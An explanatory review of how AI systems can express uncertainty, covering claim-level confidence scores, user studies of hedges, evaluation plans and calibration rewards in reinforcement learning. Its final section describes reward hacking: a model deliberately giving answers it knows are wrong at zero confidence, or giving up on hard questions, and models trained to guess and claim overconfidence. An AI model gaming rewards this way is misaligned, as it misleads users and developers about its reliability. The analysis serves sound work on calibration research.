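For a simple fact, adding a confidence label to a probability rarely helps. If a system says with 60% confidence that a bridge opened in 1931, the 60% already reflects the weak evidence, and "60%, low confidence" could make the user lower it again. The system would do better to describe the evidence, for example by saying that the only source is a travel blog. A confidence label is more useful for forecasts and scientific disputes, where the user may need to know how much the probability could change.

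### Splitting a long answer into claims

A long answer can contain dozens of claims that differ in reliability, and one confidence figure for the whole answer would hide those differences. To show them, a system can score the claims separately:

1. It splits the answer into claims that can be right or wrong on their own. "The granite bridge opened in 1931" contains two.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the bridge.
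3. It estimates confidence in each claim. One way is to turn the claim into a question, sample ten answers and count how many agree.
4. It recalibrates these scores on graded claims of the same kind.
5. It links each score to the words it applies to, so that a doubt about the year marks "1931" and not the whole sentence.

The scores are not independent. If the system has confused two bridges with similar names, most of its claims may be wrong. Two claims can also each look plausible but contradict each other, so the system needs to compare claims as well as score them.

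### What U-Lens built and found

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that shows users which parts of a long answer to check. They first asked 12 people to mark anything doubtful in long answers. The participants marked single words, whole sentences, longer passages and conflicts between sentences. For example, one noticed that an answer dated the first detection of an astronomical object to 1968 after saying that people had observed it in 1054.

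U-Lens therefore looks for doubtful items of all these sizes. To score them, Mei and colleagues took 150 answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had GPT-5.4 search the web to label 7,059 items as supported or not. They then trained a logistic regression to predict these labels from signals recorded while Qwen3-8B wrote the answers. An item's priority is its predicted chance of being unsupported. U-Lens scores conflicts between statements separately, based on how plausible each conflict is.

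The interface highlights the items in the text and lists them in order of priority. Clicking an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it.

In the main test, 18 people each used U-Lens for one answer and a simpler interface for another. The simpler interface used the same scoring model to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants had to check five items before passing the answer on to an imaginary teammate.

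With U-Lens, participants took 22 minutes on average instead of 29. They also made fewer unnecessary checks on items that contained no error, 0.13 out of five compared with 1.75. Participants said that the sentence labels often marked too much text, so they had to work out for themselves where to start. One objected that a low-confidence label on a sentence does not show exactly what is in doubt.

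U-Lens helped people find errors more than it helped them judge whether an item was wrong. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the sentence labels, a difference that could be due to chance. By the study's labels, about 97% of the items they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so they would have judged more of them correctly by calling every one wrong.

Eight participants found the cards too long or repetitive, and one said the most important part was why the system had marked the item as uncertain. Six worried that the highlights broke up their reading or drew attention away from unmarked text. The test can't show which feature saved the time, because U-Lens differed from the simpler interface in the size of the marked items, the ranking, the explanations and the suggested checks. All the participants were aged 18 to 26, and the answers came from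 a small model that makes many errors. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so more of the highlights might be false alarms.

### Why hedging every sentence removes the signal

A hedge is informative only if the system hedges wrong claims more often than right ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. If it hedges all of them, a hedged claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, which is what the user would have assumed without the hedge.

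Now suppose it hedges 80 of the 100 wrong claims and 90 of the 900 right ones. A hedged claim then has a 47% chance of being wrong (80 out of 170), and an unhedged one has a 2.4% chance (20 out of 830). In terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hedge})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedge})} = \frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

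The first fraction on the right is 0.8/0.1 = 8, so seeing a hedge multiplies the odds of an error by 8. If the system hedges every answer, that fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

Stating strong claims plainly makes the hedges on weak ones more informative. The IPCC guidance allows authors to state findings without qualifiers when the evidence is overwhelming. Builders should also remove hedges that don't reflect uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people often hedge to be polite. A model that copies this habit will attach "I think" to claims that there is no reason to doubt.

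### One answer written two ways

Suppose the travel writer asks for a short description of the bridge in Portugal. The system drafts an answer with five claims and estimates its confidence in each:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The bridge carries the station road over the river | 98% |
| It is made of granite | 97% |
| It has three arches | 95% |
| It opened in 1931 | 60% |
| It cost 1.8 million escudos | 30% |

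With a blanket disclaimer, the answer might read:

> The three-arched granite bridge carries the station road over the river. It opened in 1931 and cost 1.8 million escudos. AI can make mistakes, so please check important information.

The disclaimer is true, but it applies equally to the granite and the cost. A single score for the whole answer would be little better, because the writer still wouldn't know which claims to check. That score could be the average confidence, which is 76%, or the chance that all five claims are right, which is about 16% if their errors are independent.

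The expected number of errors is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.2, and 1.1 of these come from the last two claims. A writer with time to check two claims will find 1.1 errors on average if they check those two, compared with 0.48 if they pick two at random.

With the writer's costs from the earlier example, the system should state claims plainly above 90% confidence and hedge them between 20% and 90%. That leaves the first three claims as they are and changes the other two:

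> The granite bridge has three arches and carries the station road over the river. The opening year and the cost are much less certain. The bridge probably opened in 1931 (about 60%), but it may have been 1934. The town council's minutes from those years should show which year is right. The cost of 1.8 million escudos is little more than a guess (about 30%). The public works accounts for the opening year should give the actual figure.

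The comparison at the start of the second paragraph separates the less certain claims from the more certain ones, and the percentages show that the cost is less certain than the year. Each doubt is next to the claim it concerns, so it is less likely than a warning at the end to get lost if the writer copies only part of the answer.

Suggested checks are claims too, so the system should name a particular archive or document only if it has good reason to think it exists, and otherwise suggest a type of source. Here, the writer should confirm the year first, because if the bridge opened in 1934, the accounts for 1931 may not show its final cost.

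## Checking what users do with stated uncertainty

The hedged description of the bridge marks the year and the cost as doubtful. The travel writer might still print both without checking, or might become so wary that they look up the granite too. The builder has to test the wording on users to find out how they respond.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A warning that makes people trust the system less doesn't necessarily achieve this, because they may reject good answers along with bad ones.

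### Why lower trust is not enough

Suppose an assistant answers yes-or-no questions and gets 80% of them right. Users accept 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. When they reject an answer, they choose the opposite one, so they are right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the questions.

Now the developer adds a warning to every answer, and acceptance falls to 70% for right and wrong answers alike. Users are then right on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the questions, although a survey would show that they trusted the answers less. If the developer instead hedged only the doubtful answers, and acceptance fell to 85% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, users would be right on 78%.

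In general, if the system is right with probability $a$, and users accept a share $r$ of its right answers and $w$ of its wrong ones, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions is:

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

The difference $D = r - w$ measures how well users tell right answers from wrong ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) call it action discrimination in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. $D$ is zero for anyone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, whether they accept nearly everything or nearly nothing.

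Many experiments use a system that is right exactly half the time. The formula then becomes $0.5 + D/2$, so a uniform fall in trust does not change users' accuracy. With a system that is usually right, the same fall would make users less accurate, so these experiments can make a warning look less harmful than it is.

### What to record

An evaluator needs at least four measurements:

1. How often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, reported separately.
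2. How often they check an answer elsewhere, taken from logs of clicks and searches.
3. How often their final answers are right, compared with people who had no AI.
4. How confident they are in their own final answers.

Click logs are useful because people overstate how much they check. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked participants what they had based each answer on and recorded their clicks. Depending on the group, participants reported using the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the link titles.

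The group without AI is needed partly because people can agree with the AI without relying on it. In the same experiment, people who never saw the AI's answers gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time.

The fourth measurement shows whether people know when their final answer is likely to be wrong. A display that lowers everyone's confidence may be correcting overconfidence or making people doubt answers they had checked properly. The evaluator can tell which by comparing people's confidence on questions they got right with their confidence on questions they got wrong.

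### Hedges placed at random

Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer from memory or with one quick search. Everyone could search the web, but one group had no AI. The other three groups saw responses presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had collected these responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023 and selected them so that half were wrong. For two of these groups, half of the responses began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

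The researchers chose at random which responses to hedge, so a hedged response was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy | Desire to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

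First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine percentage points. The four-point gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance.

The random hedges probably helped by leading people to check better sources. With a system that is right half the time, accuracy rises only if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and these hedges were unrelated to which answers were right. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged responses and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both kinds, so the hedges may have made them more careful with all the responses. Even so, they did no better than people who had no AI.

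Impersonal hedges made people less likely to accept the AI's responses without improving people's accuracy. People agreed with 84.7% of unhedged responses and 70.9% of hedged ones, while their accuracy was 69.4% and 70.3%. Hedges lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the loss and the gain nearly cancelled. First-person hedges did improve accuracy, although Poelitz and colleagues summarise the whole study as finding no gain.

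They would not cancel out with a more accurate system. If the AI had been right nine times in ten and people had reacted in the same way, an impersonal hedge would have cut people's accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%, and a first-person hedge from 87.3% to 85.5%. These projections are based on an exploratory analysis, and people would probably react differently to a better system. Even so, we can't assume that the published gain from first-person hedges would carry over to an assistant that is usually right.

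Kim and colleagues also asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty. Among those who saw first-person hedges, 21% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. This difference may explain why first-person hedges had the stronger effect, but they also made people less willing to use the system, which a company might not accept.

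In a much larger experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence about how much sources agreed. These signals showed high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so they too were uninformative.

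People gave answers labelled high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and those labelled low-confidence 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The arbitrary labels therefore affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answers were correct.

The differences between types of indicator disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, as one would expect, since a label about an answer's reliability adds nothing when the truth is known. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence label and 0.41 after a low-confidence one, which Warren and colleagues take as a reason to prefer cautious labels. But high-confidence labels led to higher initial ratings, so much of the larger fall may be due to the higher starting point. The experiment recorded ratings, not decisions, so it can't show whether the labels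 would have changed what people did.

Hedges can also make an answer more persuasive. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, recorded the beliefs of 304 people before and after they read AI responses that varied in tone and detail. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people change sides. In surprisingly many cases, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. This happened more when the AI sounded unsure. Testers should therefore check that people understood a hedged answer before treating their rejection of it as caution.

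### Marks on answers, steps and words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used uncertainty scores from a model. They gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, which the model had stated when asked. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each step. The fourth saw the answer's words shaded red, with darker shading for words with lower token probabilities.

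The published agreement and accuracy figures are enough to calculate the share of right answers that people accepted, $r$, and the share of wrong answers they accepted, $w$. When the questions are yes-or-no and half the answers are right, $r$ is agreement plus accuracy minus 50%, and $w$ is agreement minus accuracy plus 50%.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
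|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 83% | 52% | 4.25 |
| Per answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 77% | 54% | 4.09 |
| Per step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 82% | 52% | 3.96 |
| Per word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 88% | 58% | 4.16 |

Per-word marks increased agreement with the AI about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people about the unmarked words, which may look verified when only a few others are red. The marks were also a poor guide to errors in principle, since token probabilities reflect the wording as well as the facts.

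People checked outside sources less when they saw per-step scores. They opened links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They may have used the diagram as a substitute for checking, and one participant said the tool had already summarised all the key information. But the diagram added arguments as well as scores, so the arguments alone could have had this effect. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), a fact-checking experiment, people also looked at the underlying evidence less often when the AI gave a written explanation, though they did consult the evidence when the explanation seemed inadequate.

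Scores for each answer and each step made people less confident in their own answers. About a third of those answers were wrong, so some loss of confidence was justified.

None of the displays changed accuracy measurably, but this doesn't show that people can't use uncertainty scores. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's scores unadjusted and didn't select questions on which the scores worked well. They also don't report how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The study was too small to detect moderate effects reliably. With 48 people per group and four wrong answers per person, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 18 percentage points in how often people accepted wrong answers. This assumes a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions, as the researchers did when planning the study.

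The results show that a more detailed display can make people less careful. They don't directly contradict the case for marking individual claims, because recalibrated scores for whole claims are quite different from token probabilities for words.

### Hedges that follow real errors

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the user. They had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimate the chance that each was right. Confidence scores based on the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people read ordinary explanations, their estimates had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the uncertainty in the models'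 probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The researchers then wrote low-, medium- and high-confidence versions of each answer, for example starting with "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Participants saw the three versions regardless of the model's internal confidence, although UC Irvine (2025) describes the wording as linked to that confidence in its press summary. Afterwards, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

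This is good evidence that people can use informative hedges, but it comes from a simulation. No participant saw matching hedges throughout. If they had, they might have learned to rely on the wording more. The researchers also picked questions from across the whole range of model confidence. In ordinary use, most answers may fall near the top of that range, where differences would be harder to convey.

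Poelitz and colleagues compared accurate hedges with inaccurate ones. In their puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI (GPT-4.1) picks one of 24 without the person seeing its choice. The 210 participants said whether they would accept each recorded move or step in. The AI had picked the right piece in 36% of the moves, so someone who rejected every move would have been right 64% of the time.

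| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Plus the description and accurate hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Plus the description and the model's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

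With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description of the chosen piece helped considerably, even without a hedge, because people could compare the description with the piece they had in mind. The researchers placed the accurate hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. With these hedges, people did about as well as those who could see the board.

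The model's own hedges appeared whenever its stated beliefs were spread over many pieces. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, hardly more than the 64% error rate for all moves. A hedge therefore multiplied the odds of an error by only about 1.3, compared with 8 in the earlier example of an informative hedge.

People accepted right moves 49% of the time when the model hedged them, compared with 87% when the same moves came without hedges. For wrong moves, hedging lowered acceptance from 57% to 41%. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. Their results favor that conclusion, but the overall difference between the model's hedges and no hedges could be due to chance. The evidence is much clearer that the model's hedges were worse than accurate ones.

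This signal was unusually weak. Across all available moves, the model's belief entropy had an AUROC of about 0.55 for detecting errors, whereas Yona and colleagues collected values of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions. Hedges based on a signal in that range should produce results between those of the two hedged conditions in the table, but this experiment didn't test such hedges.

### What users can do after rejecting an answer

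Users who get better at judging an AI's answers don't always give better final answers. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers to multiple-choice questions, but it didn't help them answer more questions correctly. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects. When people replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions.

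The participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search the web and did fairly well without AI, so becoming more suspicious helped them. This difference probably explains more of the conflict between the two accuracy results than hedge quality does, since the random hedges raised accuracy and the informative ones didn't.

Questions on which a model has low confidence also tend to be hard for people. Xu and colleagues took 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. On the held-out portion, people working alone got 28.4% right and the model got 37.7%, so handing these questions over to people would have lowered accuracy. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. They improved by about 17 points on questions the model got right, but by only about five points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

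Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2020, according to Poelitz and colleagues. Participants in the 2020 study followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure.

The remedy is to give users something they can do about a doubtful answer. Xu and colleagues also split questions into smaller parts and asked people about the parts the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on facts that required searching, but it did not improve accuracy on detecting deception. The pointer to the council minutes in the bridge description serves the same purpose.

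### Stakes, feedback and ordinary use

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. In the experiment, people rated the medical answers as less accurate than those on other topics, whatever the label. But the effect of a high or low confidence label on these ratings didn't clearly differ between topics. Higher stakes seem to have made people warier of the answer without making them more responsive to the label. Nobody in the experiment was going to take the drug, though, so a patient might behave differently.

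Feedback probably matters more. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people who repeatedly see an AI's confidence and then its results learn to correct for misleading confidence by adjusting both their general trust in the system and the weight they give to its confidence. The other experiments gave people little or no chance to learn this, so they may understate the benefit of a good display and overstate the lasting effect of a bad one. In everyday use, however, people often never learn whether an answer was right. For example, a writer who prints the wrong year for a minor bridge may not find out for years, if ever.

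None of these experiments followed people using a deployed product for their own purposes. In the survey, which comes closest, about 95% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or reading the sources provided. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. These are self-reports, and Kim and colleagues' click logs suggest that people check less than they say. Developers are in a much better position to find out what users do, because they can show a new uncertainty display to a random half of their users and compare the two groups' logs.

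### A test plan for a new display

Before such a rollout, a builder can run a controlled test:

1. Collect questions from real use, grade the system's answers, and compute the AUROC of the confidence scores on them. If the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, the display can't help users do so, and the test should wait.
2. Assign people at random to one of four versions: no AI, the AI without uncertainty, the new display with its real scores, and the same display with the scores shuffled among the answers. If the budget allows, add a fifth version in which the display marks exactly the wrong answers.
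3. Let people check answers as they normally would, and log their clicks, searches and time.
4. Record the four measurements listed earlier. Afterwards, ask people what the AI's answer was and what they took the marks to mean.
5. Compute final accuracy for the share of right answers the system has in real use, which may differ from the share in the test.
6. Repeat the test with people who learn the correct answer after each question, to see whether they come to use the display better or to ignore it.

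As a control, the shuffled display has the same number of warnings, with the same look and wording, but they are unrelated to the errors. Apart from chance, any difference in results between the real and shuffled displays must therefore come from the information in the scores. The difference between the shuffled display and one with no uncertainty shows the effect of the warnings themselves. If the shuffled display works as well as the real one, the real one is only reminding users to be careful, and the builder could replace it with something simpler.

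Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the system is right 80% of the time in real use, and the test gives these results:

| Version | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy if half the answers are right | Accuracy if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 90% | 70% | 60% | 78% |
| Shuffled scores | 80% | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Real scores | 86% | 45% | 70.5% | 79.8% |

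In a test where half the answers are right, the new display seems to add more than ten points, and shuffled warnings seem to do no harm. At the real error rate, the display adds less than two points. The information in the scores adds almost eight points, but the warnings themselves subtract six because they make people reject right answers. The builder might therefore keep the scores and mark fewer answers.

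Wrong answers are scarce when the system is good. To collect enough responses to them, it is safer to recruit more people and keep the share of errors close to the real one than to add extra wrong answers and reweight the results as in the table. People who see many errors become more suspicious than real users would be, and reweighting doesn't correct for that.

Such a test needs a larger sample than most of the published experiments used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 50%, it needs about 384 independent decisions on wrong answers in each version. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so collecting several from each person raises the number required. If each person judges four wrong answers and the correlation between their decisions is 0.2, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 615 decisions, or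 154 people, per version.

The interview study by Warren and colleagues shows why the test should ask users what they think the confidence score means. Its eight participants variously took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Users who read a score this way could check less even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, and the builder would have to change the label to fix the problem.

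The builder should decide what counts as success before seeing the results. A reasonable standard is that, at the real error rate, people who see the real scores are more accurate than people who see no uncertainty and people who see shuffled scores. A display can also succeed by saving users time at the same accuracy, as U-Lens seems to have done.

The builder should test the shuffled display only in a study with consenting participants, harmless questions and an explanation at the end, because it deliberately misleads people. In the live product, the builder should compare the real display only with the existing interface. Logs can show whether people open sources more often for answers marked doubtful than for others. They rarely show whether the user's final decision was right, so the builder also needs to grade a sample of answers and ask some users what they did with the answers they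 received.

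## Rewarding honest confidence in training

A display can't be more informative than the confidence scores behind it. If those scores are the model's own reports and they are poor, a developer who can train the model may be able to improve them. Most efforts to do this use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many questions, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. The developer therefore needs a reward that is higher when the model reports its confidence honestly than when it bluffs.

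### Guessing under a right-or-wrong reward

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an average reward of $p$, while "I don't know" earns 0. Training therefore favors guessing whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the model has only a 5% chance of naming the right year for the opening of a minor bridge.

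This reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. "1931, 99% sure" and "1931, 10% sure" both earn 1 if the year is right and 0 if it is wrong, so nothing in training makes the stated confidence more accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models that were well calibrated at first became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

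### Adding a proper scoring rule

A proper scoring rule removes the indifference. Let $q$ be the confidence the model states, let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $S(q, y)$ be a penalty. The penalty is proper if, for every $p$, its average is lowest when the model states $q = p$:

$$p\,S(p,1) + (1-p)\,S(p,0) \;\le\; p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0) \quad \text{for all } q$$

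A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best average score by stating its true chance of being right, $p$, and strictly proper if no other stated confidence $q$ does equally well. The squared error $(q-y)^2$, which the Brier score averages, is strictly proper, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The absolute error $|q-y|$ isn't proper. Its average is $p + (1-2p)q$, which falls as $q$ rises whenever $p$ is above 50%, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by claiming 100%.

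Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error from the ordinary reward, and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

To find what this earns on average, first take the squared error alone:

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The average of $y$ is $p$, so the average reward is:

$$E[R] = p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model earns an average reward of $p^2$ by stating $p$ as its confidence. Stating any other figure lowers the average reward by the square of that figure's distance from $p$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

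Any single answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so in practice the probability $p$ is the share of right answers among cases the model can't tell apart. The reward can't make a model separate two questions that look equally familiar to it.

### What the reward pays for spread

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. It could report its confidence in several ways:

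| Stated confidence | Reward where $p$ = 0.9 | Reward where $p$ = 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 90% or 30%, by coin toss | 0.63 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% every time | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 90% and 30%, matching $p$ | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The right-or-wrong reward would give all four 0.60. The last two both have an ECE of zero, but RLCR gives 0.09 more to the one whose confidence varies with its accuracy. That difference is its resolution in Murphy's decomposition (both groups are 0.3 away from the average of 0.6, and 0.3² = 0.09). The coin toss shows that varying the confidence doesn't raise the reward if the variation is unrelated to accuracy.

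A model that can't distinguish the two halves will learn to report 60% confidence for both. That is honest, but it leaves the user no better off than assistant A did.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require combining facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question but left out one or both of the relevant ones in two thirds of cases, so some questions were much harder than others. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence.

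| | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Brier score, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| ECE, six unfamiliar datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six unfamiliar datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The ordinary reward seems to have left the model claiming near-certainty every time. The table lists an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which are the scores a model would get if it were right on 63% of questions and always stated 100% confidence. The five reasoning models mentioned at the start stated confidence that tracked their accuracy closely, so MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* is too sweeping when it says that today's most capable reasoning models all claim near-certainty every time.

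RLCR made calibration on HotpotQA nearly perfect, but discrimination was only moderate. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, though the trained model would have scored 0.235, only slightly worse, by stating 62% on every answer. Stating that constant could account for more than four fifths of the fall, and only the rest helps a user decide which answers to check.

The model may already have had most of this information. When Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each of the ordinary model's answers, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's. Those probabilities were badly calibrated, but a developer could fix that with a few hundred graded answers. A second model, trained to grade the first one's answers, reached 0.66. RLCR did better on the unfamiliar datasets, where the AUROC fell to 0.60 for the token probabilities and 0.58 for the grader.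 It also doesn't need access to token probabilities or a second model.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained the same base model with RLCR on HotpotQA and found that its confidence scores were worse at separating correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.57 on that dataset. Its ECE was 0.07, and its accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 56.3% for the ordinary reward. The two groups' set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but developers evidently can't count on RLCR to reach the other group's AUROC of 0.69.

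The choice of model seems to matter more. On mathematical tests, Lee and Lee measured an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 for the newer Qwen3-8B, both trained on mathematics with RLCR. Token probabilities from Qwen3-8B's ordinary training run also reached 0.76. This fits the idea that the reward mainly teaches a model to report a signal it already has.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the written analysis of uncertainty caused the gain. Asking the ordinary model to write one lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model's answers raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut their length from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward, and a developer who needs short answers can leave out the analysis.

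Fine-tuning a model on good examples of doubt before training it with the reward can help. Before training a model on mathematics with RLCR, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 solutions with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The resulting model reached an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics, compared with 0.67 without this step. But accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

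### Paying a model to be wrong

RLCR's reward needs its correctness term because, without it, a model can often score best by giving answers it knows are wrong. Suppose a developer rewards only the Brier part, $-(q-y)^2$. A model that has probability $p$ of being right and honestly states that confidence earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.24 when $p$ is 60%. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong, such as "banana", and states 0% confidence, it earns 0, the highest possible reward. This option is always available, even though the model can rarely be certain of a right answer.

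Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They write $f(c)$ for the reward when an answer given with confidence $c$ is right, and $g(c)$ for the reward when it is wrong. Their definition of a safe reward has three parts:

1. $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
2. Honest confidence gives the best average reward.
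3. The average reward at honest confidence rises with the chance of being right, so that trying harder always pays.

For smooth functions, these conditions reduce to something a developer can check in a minute. The average reward is $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. For honesty to be best, its slope has to be zero at $c = p$, which links the two functions:

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c}$$

Tan and colleagues require this common ratio to be negative, which makes $f$ rise and $g$ fall. When the link holds, the slope of the honest average reward $c f(c) + (1-c) g(c)$ is $f(c) - g(c)$. So the third condition is that a right answer must earn more than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, we only need to check that $f$ is not below $g$ near zero confidence.

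RLCR passes because right and wrong answers both score 0 at zero confidence. The Brier part alone fails because a right answer scores −1 there and a wrong one scores 0. A reward that includes the correctness term can also fail. If a developer doubles the weight on the squared error, a right answer at zero confidence scores 1 − 2 = −1. A model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right then scores $p(2p-1)$ on average. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up, which scores 0, on any question it would probably get wrong.

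Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. They also tried a logarithmic penalty, under which giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying to answer when the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

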